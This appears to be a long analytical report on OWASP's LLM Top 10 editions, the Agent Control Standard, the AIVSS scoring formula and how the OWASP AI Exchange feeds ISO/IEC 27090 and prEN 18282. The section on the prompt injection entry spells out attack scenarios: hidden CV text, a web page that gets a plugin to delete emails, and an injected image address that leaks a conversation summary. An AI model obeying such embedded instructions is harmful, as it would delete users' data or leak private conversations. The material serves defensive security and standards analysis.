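OWASP explained how the group compiled its list when it released version 1.1 on 16 October 2023. Members brainstormed for a month and wrote up 43 threats, then cut these to ten through several rounds of voting. A small team worked out examples and defences for each and put the text out for public review. The cut from 43 to ten matters most, but OWASP's account gives no vote totals, so readers can't tell whether the tenth risk was a clear choice or narrowly beat the eleventh.

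OWASP's whole process took about four months, compared with roughly four years for ISO/IEC 27090. The two documents have a similar form, with a page or more on each threat and its remedies. OWASP was faster because it held no national ballots and had no duty to answer every comment.

OWASP's older web list is based on firmer evidence than its LLM list. Companies that test software contribute their results, and OWASP calculates the share of tested applications in which each kind of flaw appeared at least once. For the 2021 edition, it chose eight of the ten categories from these data and the other two from a survey of practitioners. The survey compensates for a delay in the data, because testers can count only the flaws they already know how to find. The LLM group had no comparable data in 2023, when few companies used LLM applications. Wilson has since said that the risks were purely theoretical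 at the time.

### Three editions, and a separate list for agents

The second edition, named "2025", came out in November 2024. Malware News reported that Wilson's team prepared it by surveying security experts about new risks that might be missing from the team's data. OWASP (2026) dates the third edition to 3 August 2026, though the press announcement came on 2 September. The editions were therefore about 15 and 21 months apart. The document grew from 46 pages to 122, according to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

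The table lists each risk's rank under its latest name, with "overreliance" from 2023 counted as an earlier version of misinformation and "model denial of service" as an earlier version of unbounded consumption.

| Risk | What goes wrong | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Something the model reads changes its behaviour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals confidential data | 6 | 2 | 2 |
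| Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its job needs | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | A model, dataset or component from outside is unsafe | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | An attacker tampers with the training data or the model | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | Requests overload the service or run up huge bills | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | People or programs act on a wrong answer | 9 | 9 | 7 |
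| Hidden context exposure | Users extract instructions and other material meant to stay hidden | – | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | An attacker exploits the index in which the model looks up documents | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | Other software runs or displays the model's output unchecked | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Insecure plugin design | Add-ons accept unsafe input or lack access control | 7 | – | – |
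| Model theft | An attacker copies the model | 10 | – | – |

The 2025 edition of OWASP's LLM top ten dropped two entries and added two. Model theft no longer has its own entry, but OWASP now mentions cloning a model through queries under unbounded consumption. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that OWASP kept the same ten categories in 2026 and changed the order of eight.

Unbounded consumption rose the most, by four places. A reasoning model or an agent can turn one request into hundreds of operations, so an attacker can impose large costs while spending almost nothing. Improper output handling fell the most, by five places, even though OWASP widened the entry. But ranks are relative, and a company that displays model output in a web page is no safer than in 2024.

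The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, from December 2025, has its own numbering and covers risks such as goal hijacking and rogue agents. OWASP now distinguishes between a model that works as a component inside an application, which the LLM list covers, and one that acts by itself, with tools and a memory. The distinction is blurred, since excessive agency concerns tools and permissions but ranks third on the LLM list, so a team that builds an email agent has to read both lists.

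### What 7,714 incidents changed

Critics of ranking by vote usually object that it measures what experts worry about, which may differ from what goes wrong. For the 2026 edition, OWASP tried to address this objection with evidence. According to ReversingLabs, a security company that interviewed Wilson, the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built programs to sort them, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

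The practitioner vote and the incident record differed sharply on two risks. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, while the incident record placed it near the top. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection won the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. At least ten other risks must therefore have had more incidents, and since the published list contains only nine others, OWASP left out at least one risk with more recorded incidents than the one it ranked first.

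OWASP attributes the low count to what it calls a defence effect. It argues that teams work hard to prevent prompt injection, so few clean examples reach a public database and the count understates the danger. This may well be true, but it is difficult to test, because the count would also be low if the attack were rare.

The way the records are compiled suggests other explanations. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in products that many customers install, so a bank has little reason to file an entry if an attacker hijacks its own assistant. Prompt injection is also usually a means to another harm. If instructions in an email make an agent leak a file, a classifier could reasonably label the case as injection, disclosure or excessive agency, and that choice affects the totals. Misinformation may instead be overcounted, because a database of AI harms includes accidents as well as attacks.

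The weights alone also don't explain why prompt injection stayed first. It ranked first in the vote and eleventh in the incident data, so if OWASP had taken a weighted average of the two ranks, it would have scored 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11, or 3.5. Invicti reports that the vote and the data fully agreed about sensitive information disclosure. If both ranked it second, it would have scored 2 and taken first place. OWASP could have reached its published order by averaging scores instead of ranks, if prompt injection had a large enough lead in the vote.

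OWASP defends the low weight of the data by arguing that one noisy year should not overturn the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. That is reasonable for a first attempt, given the state of the records. But the three-to-one ratio is also an expert judgement, so the experts decide how far the data can correct them. For a company deciding where to spend money, the two rankings are probably more useful apart than combined. It can then test for risks that experts fear but nobody records, and check its own logs for risks that experts ignore but that are common in the databases.

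Still, the hijacking tests by CAISI and Gray Swan support ranking prompt injection high, regardless of the vote. They show that skilled attackers can succeed against leading models, but they don't measure how often people attempt such attacks.

### The entry on prompt injection

Each entry is a short guide for developers. The prompt injection entry in version 1.1 has a definition, examples, defences, attack scenarios and links to research. OWASP defined the risk as crafted input that makes an LLM unknowingly carry out an attacker's intentions. The entry covered direct and indirect injection. It called a model hijacked through a web page or file a "confused deputy", a program that someone else tricks into misusing its authority.

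In one of the scenarios, an applicant hides text in a CV so that the recruiter's LLM recommends the applicant whatever the CV contains. In another, a user asks an LLM for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction to delete the user's emails, and a plugin deletes them.

In a third scenario, the user again asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains hidden instructions for the model to add an image to its answer. The image's address points to the attacker's server and contains a summary of the private conversation. When the user's browser tries to load the image, it sends that summary to the attacker, even if the user doesn't click on anything.

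OWASP stated that no foolproof prevention exists within the model and recommended five measures:

- give the model only the access it needs;
- require the user's approval for actions such as sending or deleting email;
- mark untrusted content as such;
- treat the model as an untrusted user;
- check its inputs and outputs by hand from time to time.

The first two would work well against the deleted emails but do little about the image, because writing an answer requires no special permission and involves no request to send anything. To stop that attack, the application must refuse images from unknown addresses. This measure belongs under output handling, so a developer who read only the top entry could miss it. The 2026 edition now explicitly covers this kind of automatic loading, but in tenth place.

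Later editions widened the entry. The 2025 text, which *OWASP LLM01* reproduces, added simulated attacks to the list of defences and an accidental injection to the list of scenarios. In 2026 OWASP also covered instructions hidden in images, audio and video, and instructions that persist in an agent's memory after the session ends. The current definition includes input from a legitimate user that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, so it covers some events that are not attacks.

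The main advice has changed too. Wilson told ReversingLabs that prompt injection had at first seemed comparable to SQL injection, an old database attack that careful programmers can largely avoid. He now considers prompt injection unavoidable. OWASP's 2026 list tells developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that a fooled model can't break anything important. Vassilev and colleagues at NIST suggest designing on the same assumption, which fits the test results better than the assumption that a filter can be perfect.

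Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with part of this. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs enough freedom to find and repair its own weaknesses, so restricting it for safety may make it less secure. He would focus instead on detecting failures quickly and correcting their causes. This argument has some force for an agent that maintains software, but much less for an assistant that reads email from strangers, which doesn't need to be able to send files to do its job well.

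### The Agent Control Standard

Limiting an agent is harder than telling developers to do it, partly because every agent platform sets limits differently. The Agent Control Standard is an attempt to create a common method. Fogel (2026), whose employer, Pillar Security, is a founding contributor to the standard, reports in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* that version 0.1.0 became public on 27 May 2026. OWASP did not write the standard; it said in the 2 September announcement that it had received it as a donation (OWASP, 2026).

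The standard specifies how an agent platform should let outside software intervene while the agent runs, as OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* explains. The platform provides "hooks", which are fixed points at which it pauses and asks a separate program what to do. Suppose an agent that reads email decides to send a spreadsheet to an unfamiliar address:

1. Before the email tool runs, the platform stops at a hook and describes the intended action to the policy program.
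2. The policy program applies the company's rules, for example that no attachment goes outside the company without approval.
3. It allows the action, changes it or blocks it.
4. The platform carries out the decision and records it.

The company writes the rule once and can, in principle, use it on every platform that supports the standard. The specification also covers the logs and an inventory of the agent's components. Like other limits on permissions, the rule holds however cleverly the attacker words the email, but it can't catch a misleading summary. It also has no effect on platforms without the hooks.

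OWASP uses the word "standard" more loosely than ISO does, evidently to mean an open technical specification that it hopes many companies will follow. No formal body has voted on the document. The launch announcement, which 01net carried as *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents*, stressed that the specification is free to use, neutral between vendors, and not owned or controlled by any single company. Many successful computing standards began this way, but version 0.1.0 is a proposal until many companies follow it. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* is a rival with nearly the same name and the same initials. If large platforms split between the two, companies will have to write their rules twice, which is the problem both were meant to solve.

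### Scoring a flaw in an agent

A ranked list covers risks in general, but a security team also has to decide which specific flaws to fix first. Teams usually do this with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 but takes little account of what an AI agent might do with a flaw. An OWASP project therefore built an extension, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The project released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026, according to *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026). This appears to be the latest version, so AIVSS has not yet reached a finished 1.0.

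The assessor starts with *B*, the flaw's CVSS score, and rates the agent on ten characteristics: whether it acts without approval, how powerful its tools are, how far ordinary language directs it, how much it relies on its surroundings, how unpredictable it is, how hard its decisions are to trace, how long it remembers, whether it can switch identities, whether it works with other agents, and whether it can modify itself. Each gets 0, 0.5 or 1, and *F* is the total. *T* reflects known exploits and is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a demonstration exists, and 0.5 if neither is known. *M* reflects the defences and is 1 for weak ones, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The score is

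[*B* + (10 − *B*) × (*F* / 10) × *T*] × *M*

OWASP gives the example of an agent that keeps using an administrator's login details from an earlier session. The flaw has a CVSS score of 8.7, and the agent's characteristics add up to 8. The increase is (10 − 8.7) × 0.8 × 0.97, or about 1.01. With weak defences, this brings the score to 9.7 and moves the flaw from "high" to "critical".

A minor flaw's score rises much more. In the same agent, a CVSS score of 2 would become 2 + 8 × 0.8 × 0.97, or 8.2. The gap between the two flaws shrinks from 6.7 points to 1.5 because the score now depends mostly on the agent. OWASP intends this, and advises companies to restrict the agent in such cases, since patching the flaw would barely lower the risk. That advice is sound if the flaw gives an attacker a way to steer the agent, but otherwise 8.2 seems to overstate the risk.

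The rating of the defences affects the score more than anything else. Removing one of the ten characteristics entirely would lower the score of 9.7 by only about 0.1, while rating the defences as partial would lower it to 8.1 and rating them as strong to 6.5. The highest score any flaw can receive is 8.3 with partial defences and 6.7, which counts as medium, with strong ones. A company that wants a better score therefore has an incentive to overrate its defences. OWASP tries to prevent this by assuming defences are weak unless the assessor can show that they are effective and have been validated. A hijacking test like CAISI's would be good evidence, but OWASP sets no attack success rate that separates strong defences from partial ones.

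OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional until companies report how well defences work in practice. It also warns users not to average scores or read anything into the difference between 9.4 and 9.7, because the scores rank flaws without measuring how much worse one is than another. The same warning applies to the formula, which adds up ten rough ratings as if they all mattered equally. The formula is probably good enough for sorting flaws into a few broad groups.

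The same document contains a list of ten agent risks separate from the December 2025 list, with an appendix that matches the two. It orders the risks from most to least severe, as judged by experts, with tool misuse first and manipulation of the agent's goals and instructions last. That last risk is similar to prompt injection, which ranks first on the LLM list. The agent and LLM lists differ in scope, but two OWASP groups placed such similar risks at opposite ends that no single order should be treated as settled.

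### Who uses the lists

OWASP says readers downloaded the 2026 edition over 10,000 times in its first 48 hours, and the project has more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn. Those figures show interest, but a download doesn't show that anybody changed a product, so commercial use is better evidence. Citadelo sells attacks on clients' AI systems "aligned with" the list, and Pillar is adopting the Agent Control Standard across its platform. The scoring project published a table linking its risks to AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI agents.

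Government use is mostly indirect. OWASP credits staff of NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA in the scoring system, including Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the first author of NIST's catalogue of attacks. NIST's sample text for the Cyber AI Profile refers readers to OWASP's guidance. The OECD includes the LLM list in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. None of this obliges an agency or its suppliers to follow the list, and a credit for an individual is not an endorsement by the employer.

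Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, OWASP urged governments in an open letter to adopt practical security standards from open organisations such as itself. John Sotiropoulos, a core contributor, named the LLM list as the first such standard that came to mind. When Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit* covered the appeal, the governments at the summit had not yet responded, but people from cybersecurity agencies had reacted well.

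### Vendors and checklists

Many of the people who rank the risks work for companies that sell protection against them. OWASP announced F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo as sponsors in September 2026, and Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* mentions that company's sponsorship. Wilson is now an executive at the security company Exabeam. The closest ties are to Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. TechIntelPro's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for AI Governance* names Zenity's Rock Lambros and Michael Bargury as coordinators of the Agent Control Standard, and Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* names Lambros as a leader of the LLM list alongside Wilson. In OWASP's press release, Bargury praised the list for moving excessive agency, a risk that companies like Zenity sell products to reduce, up to third place.

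OWASP responds to concerns about sponsors' influence by pointing to its public review of each entry and to contributors from AI developers, cloud companies and universities as well as security firms. The list's content offers some support for this defence. Removing tools an agent doesn't need, which reduces excessive agency, is free and earns vendors nothing, and incident data also supported ranking that risk highly. There is little sign that sponsors have distorted the ranking, but public review doesn't show who voted for each entry. ISO's experts also have employers with interests, but ISO/IEC ballots limit their influence by giving each country one vote. OWASP could get some of the same protection by publishing security vendors' rankings separately from everyone else's.

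Another complaint is that companies treat a top ten as a list of boxes to tick. Citadelo's article turns the 2026 edition into a nine-point "checklist" and offers a test against it. A company could complete the checklist and still be exposed to any of the 33 threats that the volunteers voted out in 2023. The numbering also changes between editions, so anyone who cites an entry has to give the year. A contract that required protection against "LLM07" would have covered insecure plugins in 2023, leaked system prompts in the 2025 edition and misinformation in 2026.

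OWASP replies that the lists are practical guidance, and the 2026 edition states that neither the LLM list nor the agent list covers everything. The OECD's catalogue likewise describes the LLM list as imposing no rules or certification. OWASP's actions weaken this defence a little. It asked governments to adopt the list as a standard, and the 2026 edition has an appendix linking the ten risks to nine other frameworks, which is most useful to people who have to demonstrate compliance.

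A checklist is somewhat useful for items an auditor can check, such as whether an agent needs approval before it sends email. It fails for prompt injection as a whole, because OWASP doesn't specify how much resistance is enough. A buyer using the list in a contract would do better to ask the supplier, for each risk that applies, what the system could do if the attack succeeded, who tested it, and how many attempts the testers had.

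## How the OWASP AI Exchange feeds ISO and European standards

OWASP publishes its top ten lists directly for developers and buyers. Another OWASP project, the AI Exchange, also tries to get its text into formal standards. It has offered material for ISO/IEC 27090, the international guidance on threats to AI systems, and for prEN 18282, a draft European standard for the EU's AI Act. The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

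### An open guide with chosen authors

The Exchange grew out of a guide to AI security and privacy that Rob van der Veer ran at OWASP. OWASP's *AI Exchange* website now offers 383 pages of free guidance. It tries to cover all threats, whereas a top ten list leaves most of them out. It groups threats by whether the attacker gets in through the model's inputs, during development, or through a conventional attack on the running system. Other parts deal with general controls, testing and privacy.

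OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter* gives the project's position as "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards". Its roadmap is to finish version 1.0, then feed it into at least the AI Act and ISO/IEC 27090. The charter also waives copyright, so anyone, including a standards committee, can copy, change or sell the text without asking or crediting OWASP.

The project works in public on GitHub, where anyone can suggest a correction, and it invites newcomers to contribute. But a chosen group produces the content, and OWASP describes the Exchange as a think tank of "selected experts". Van der Veer assembled the group himself and counted 35 members in May 2024 and 50 in July. Relying on a chosen group probably makes the guide more coherent than an open wiki would be, but the charter has no rule for choosing the experts, so an outsider can't tell which views the selection left out.

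### What a liaison allows

At first the Exchange's text reached the European committee because van der Veer had a seat there. He represented the Netherlands in working group 5 of JTC 21, the joint committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. The working group writes the AI Act's cybersecurity standard and keeps in touch with ISO about ISO/IEC 27090. In *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*, a message to OWASP's board, van der Veer (2024) explained that OWASP's involvement had depended entirely on him, and that some people in the process didn't take OWASP seriously because it was not an official standards organisation.

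OWASP applied for a formal liaison in January 2024, and the national members of CEN and CENELEC approved it after a six-week vote. The arrangement works like this:

1. OWASP pays about 700 dollars a year for each working group it joins. Its representatives can then read the group's documents and attend its meetings.
2. They can offer text and comment on drafts. The experts in the group decide what to keep.
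3. When the draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC send it to their national members for the public enquiry. Each national body collects comments from people and companies in its own country.
4. The national bodies vote, and OWASP does not. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* states that interested parties have no vote of their own.

A volunteer who wants to influence the vote has to persuade a national standards body, usually through the national committee that tracks the European committee's work.

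Van der Veer already had most of these modest rights through his Dutch seat. He expected the liaison to make others see the text as input from an official partner rather than "something that Rob and his team have been preparing". Colleagues could also join him or take his place, which made the work less dependent on his availability.

### Free text in a paid document

The European Commission set out the copyright and confidentiality rules in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Experts assign CEN and CENELEC the right to exploit their contributions, for the benefit of the national bodies that sell the standards. The experts may still use their own text as long as this doesn't damage the exploitation of the joint work.

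The last condition hardly affects the Exchange, because OWASP gave up its rights before the committee saw the text. The original text stays free to use whatever the committee does with its copy. But if the working group rewrites a paragraph, the new wording falls under the committee's copyright rules, and OWASP can't simply paste it into its website.

Working documents also have to stay within the participating bodies. OWASP's representatives may see how the group has changed a passage, but the wider community that helped write it may not, at least until the enquiry. Even then, the draft isn't free everywhere. DIN (2026) priced the German edition of prEN 18282 from 149.80 euros.

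The law makes an exception for harmonised standards that form part of EU law. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by the campaign group Public.Resource.Org, that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards once it has cited them in the Official Journal, but not that it must disclose drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, which have no legal effect. People could therefore get the final European text free from the Commission, but only once it is too late to change it.

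### ISO/IEC 27090: advice for any organisation

ISO/IEC 27090 is for organisations of every kind and size that develop or use AI, and ISO/IEC describe its purpose as providing information. A clause on mitigations, including how they interact with one another, follows the clauses on threats. One annex links attacks to the stages of a system's life and to the assets they endanger. Another covers federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data.

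IsecT's guide, *ISO/IEC 27090*, criticises the standard for concentrating on determined attackers while largely ignoring accidents, bugs and insiders. The first two complaints are a little unfair, because a document about security threats is bound to be mostly about attacks. The complaint about insiders is stronger, because an employee who alters training data is also an attacker and has unusually good access.

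The extent of the Exchange's contribution is hard to verify. In February 2025, van der Veer (2025) told the board in *OWASP's role in standardization* that OWASP had contributed the Exchange's security framework to both standards. OWASP's website now says the Exchange "shaped" ISO/IEC 27090. Both statements come from OWASP, and neither identifies a clause that came from the Exchange. ISO standards don't name the author of each passage, and the copyright waiver means that no committee has to credit the Exchange.

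Similar content would not settle the question either. Poisoning, evasion and model theft appear in every catalogue of attacks, including NIST's, so two documents can both cover them without one being copied from the other. The claim is still credible because van der Veer took part in the ISO project and had a large body of text to offer while the committee was drafting, but outsiders can't check how large the contribution was.

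The European liaison can explain only part of the AI Exchange's influence on the ISO text, because comments on ISO's committee draft closed in March 2024, two months before van der Veer reported that OWASP had signed its agreement with CEN and CENELEC. Any AI Exchange material that entered the text before then came through individual experts and the contacts between the two working groups.

### prEN 18282: requirements for high-risk systems

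Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, output or performance, and leaves the technical detail to standards. CEN-CENELEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which is meant to supply that detail, covers data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in models. It leaves the conventional security of servers and networks to other standards.

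CEN and CENELEC could not simply have adopted ISO/IEC 27090 for this purpose, because it contains only advice, and a company can't show that it meets a requirement by following advice. The Commission is also wary of international texts. It rejected ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on managing AI within an organisation, as a way of meeting the Act's rules on quality management, partly because "risk" means different things in the two texts.

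The same problem might come up again. A note in prEN 18282, drawing on ISO's information security vocabulary, describes cybersecurity risk as the chance that a threat will "cause harm to an organization", whereas the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights. The draft's introduction also mentions those harms and the draft includes the Act's definition of risk, so the Commission may be satisfied. But a company that read only the note could protect itself and overlook harm to other people, such as job applicants.

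#### How a company decides whether a defence is good enough

According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for judging whether a solution adequately achieves a goal related to a particular vulnerability. There is no list of approved products or techniques. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, has to work through a series of steps. For a model that ranks CVs and retrains on each month's hires, they might go as follows:

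1. Describe the circumstances: what the system is for, who can reach it, and which assets need protection, such as the hiring records.
2. Identify the vulnerabilities. Anyone who can edit those records can influence the next version of the model.
3. Identify the threats, here a recruiter or an intruder who adds false records to favour certain applicants.
4. Decide which of the resulting risks are relevant.
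5. Choose measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and "control" the attack.
6. Test the system against acceptance criteria.
7. Document all of this.

"Control" has a narrower meaning in step 5 than in NIST's catalogue, where it covers any checkable defence. In prEN 18282, a control only limits or contains the consequences of an attack over time, for example by letting the company return quickly to last month's model. Someone reading this European draft alongside NIST's catalogue or the Exchange can easily compare the wrong things.

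Step 6 determines how objective the criteria are. The draft has about three pages on testing, with headings for poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality and red-teaming, and a welcome separate heading for what the tester assumes the attacker knows. The acceptance criteria take up less than a page, which is hardly enough to set a pass mark for each attack, so the provider probably still makes much of the decision.

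The introduction gives providers more choice. If a technique is not "reasonably attainable", they may use another measure and justify it in their technical documentation. This is sensible in a field where many defences fail, and it spares small companies from buying something that doesn't suit their systems. But it may clash with the checklist that the Commission will use to assess the finished standard. Under that checklist, the standard should have clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and reproducible tests that demonstrate compliance objectively. CEN and CENELEC can't easily meet these criteria by adding a maximum attack success rate, because laboratories have not yet agreed on a test for one.

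#### Old attacks and new ones

The space given to each attack suggests that the drafters mainly had classifiers in mind. Data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial inputs each get two or three pages, with a separate heading for every kind of measure. Threats to generative AI, including language models, share one subsection of about a page. That balance suits a model that scores applicants from a table of data, but it suits a recruiter's language model much less well, because an applicant can hide instructions in a CV.

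The definitions in prEN 18282 cover both direct and indirect prompt injection, but indirect prompt injection overlaps with data poisoning. The definition of data poisoning comes from the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 27090, so here at least we can see text moving from one standard to another. In prEN 18282, it includes the poisoning of data that a model retrieves or reads while in use. prEN 18282 defines indirect prompt injection as instructions embedded in data that the system later processes, including retrieved documents. If someone plants a document containing instructions in a company's files and an assistant obeys them, the attack fits both definitions. The company then has to decide whether to follow the detailed measures for poisoning or the short subsection on generative AI.

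A note to the poisoning definition also borrows a meaning of "data manipulation" from ISO/IEC 19761, a standard for measuring software size that has nothing to do with attacks. Mistakes like these are normal in a draft, and an enquiry is meant to find them, but it is unclear whether the committee can correct them in time.

### Fifteen months from draft to enquiry

The record of the project looks like this:

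| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | Start of the project in DIN's records |
| 7 February 2025 | The working group's draft goes to the Commission and EU countries for comment |
| 27 August 2025 | Due date for the enquiry |
| 7 May 2026 | The enquiry opens |
| 15 July 2026 | Comments close in Germany |
| 12 January 2027 | Planned publication |

DIN's *Artificial intelligence* gives the start date, and van der Veer reported the February consultation. CEN's catalogue entry for the draft gives the due date and the planned publication date, and shows that the enquiry opened more than eight months late.

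The group had a draft ready three months after the official start. Its members had been working on the subject for longer than that, but having the Exchange's text must have helped. Getting from that draft to the enquiry took another 15 months. Ready-made text can shorten the writing, but it does much less to speed up agreement among governments, companies and the Commission.

The Commission's review may explain some of the delay. In February 2025 about a dozen officials examined all the draft standards for the AI Act. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission did not say which of these problems applied to prEN 18282.

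The whole programme was late by then. Euronews (2025) reported in April that standards due in August 2025 would slip into 2026. In slides for the Council of the EU, the standards bodies blamed the technical difficulty, the time needed for consensus, and the large number of experts who had joined with no experience of drafting standards. According to the slides, the Act's high-risk requirements would take effect in August 2026 and the first standards would be ready in the third or fourth quarter of that year, so companies would have had to comply at about the time the standards arrived, or earlier. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (ETUC, 2025), these were not expected to affect the work on standards significantly.

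CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the result of the enquiry on prEN 18282. Even if the draft passed and they publish it in January 2027, companies won't gain the legal presumption until the Commission assesses the text and cites it in the Official Journal. The Commission could write its own "common specifications" if it finds the standards inadequate. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but was considering guidance to fill the gap.

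### The measures of October 2025

CEN and CENELEC had already tried to clear the committee's desk. On 30 September 2025 their technical boards stopped it from registering new projects that did not support the AI Act until the enquiries on the required standards were complete, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). Two weeks later the boards went further. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two main changes, intended to make the key standards available by the end of 2026:

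- A small drafting group of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive them "for information and final comments" before the enquiry.
- If the enquiry vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC would publish the standard without the usual second ballot, called the Formal Vote.

They did not name the six drafts, so it is unclear whether prEN 18282 was among them. Either way, the second change matters more for prEN 18282, because it reached its enquiry after the boards' decision.

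Normally the committee collects comments during the enquiry, revises the text, and sends the revised version to the national bodies for the Formal Vote. Without that vote, there is no technical revision, and under CEN's standing rules staff publish the draft that the members approved with only editorial corrections. CEN and CENELEC have promised to address the other comments in the next version of each standard, which the committee is to start preparing immediately after publication.

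A national body that noticed the overlap between data poisoning and prompt injection could normally vote yes, attach a comment, and expect the committee to fix the definitions before the Formal Vote. If the committee skips the Formal Vote, approval means accepting the definitions as they are. CEN warns members about this in its voting rules and tells them to approve a draft only if they could accept it without their own technical comments. A member with a useful but not vital correction has to choose between delaying a standard that companies are waiting for and letting a known mistake through.

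The ordinary rules already allow standards to skip the Formal Vote under certain conditions. The 2025 decision was exceptional because it was made in advance for a whole set of first-of-their-kind standards. A first standard on AI security is likely to need many technical changes after the enquiry, while an update to a familiar test method may need few.

#### The objections

Several of the key people involved opposed the decision, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025). The law firm CMS titled its note on the measures *Speed vs Safety* (2025). The drafting group is the more obvious target for criticism, because it moves the writing from working groups that any national expert can join to a few selected people. The other experts still see the text, but by then the timetable discourages large changes.

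CEN and CENELEC answered that the measures were exceptional and temporary, that the working groups would see every draft, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. This is a fair defence of the drafting group alone, since somebody has to write the first version and a room full of people new to drafting would do it poorly. It is a weaker defence of the two measures together, because the enquiry becomes the main opportunity for everyone outside the small group to object, and a positive vote then postpones their technical comments to a later edition.

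Skipping a revision and a ballot probably saves some months, but prEN 18282 had already lost more than eight months before its enquiry opened. Its planned publication date is still just outside the boards' target.

### Following a control from the website to the standard

An obvious way to test OWASP's claim would be to take one defence from the Exchange and look for the same wording in prEN 18282. The free sample of the draft doesn't allow this, because it ends among the definitions and the measures themselves are in the paid text. The outlines can be compared:

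| | AI Exchange | ISO/IEC 27090 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Practical guidance | Information and advice | Requirements that support a law |
| Arrangement | By the attacker's way in | By type of threat | By type of attack, then by kind of measure |
| Conventional IT security | Included | Versions of conventional attacks specific to AI, in an annex | Left to other standards |
| Who approves the text | The project | National bodies worldwide | National bodies in Europe |
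| Cost to readers | Free | Final draft from 233.60 euros | Draft from 149.80 euros |

The European draft organizes the subject differently from the Exchange, narrows it to what the Act requires, and adds steps for documenting decisions. Individual measures may still follow the Exchange closely.

Guidance from the AI Exchange is often too loose for a harmonised standard. For example, if the website advises checking where training data came from, developers can ignore the advice and volunteers can improve it at any time. In a standard, the same advice needs a condition that an assessor can check, such as the provider keeping a record of the source of every dataset. It also has to make sense for both a hospital scanner and a hiring tool, and it stays fixed until the next edition. A committee that tightens the guidance to meet these requirements may lose some of the practical judgement that made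 it worth borrowing.

### One expert, several seats

Van der Veer signed his February 2025 message as a member of the OWASP AI Exchange, two other OWASP projects, the software company SIG, the ISO/IEC 27090 project and the European working group. He had helped write the source text and put it forward, and he served alongside the people who decided whether to use it.

There is a good case for letting van der Veer work on both standards. Few people understand attacks on AI well enough to write about them precisely, and fewer still will spend years in committee meetings. According to van der Veer, the European group needed outside help with a difficult subject, and OWASP provided it. A person who works on both standards can also keep them from contradicting each other, which helps companies that have to follow both.

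He also told the OWASP board that a seat at the table would bring "great exposure". He proposed a press campaign presenting OWASP as a leader in pragmatic standards, timed for the week when the results of the first European consultation were due. Wanting recognition for unpaid work is harmless enough, but he had promised the sponsor a success, so he was not the ideal judge of whether a rival text was better.

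The national votes give some protection, since one enthusiastic expert can't win a vote among countries alone. They are less likely to catch what the group never considered, because most national bodies react to the draft they are given, and few have specialists who would notice a missing threat or a defence that has performed badly in tests.

Agreement between the Exchange, ISO/IEC 27090 and prEN 18282 is weaker evidence for a piece of advice if the Exchange supplied that advice to the other two. In that case, the repetition shows only that two committees found no reason to remove it, though a security manager who finds it in all three might think that three groups of experts reached it independently. The committees' acceptance is worth something, but it doesn't show whether anyone has measured the defence.

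#### Would disclosure help?

Outsiders can find out very little about who sits on the European committee. Its internal platform shows no affiliation for an expert other than the national body that appointed them. When participants use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes, the code of conduct bars them from revealing who else attended or whom those people work for. Van der Veer's roles are known because he listed them on a public mailing list, which the rules did not require.

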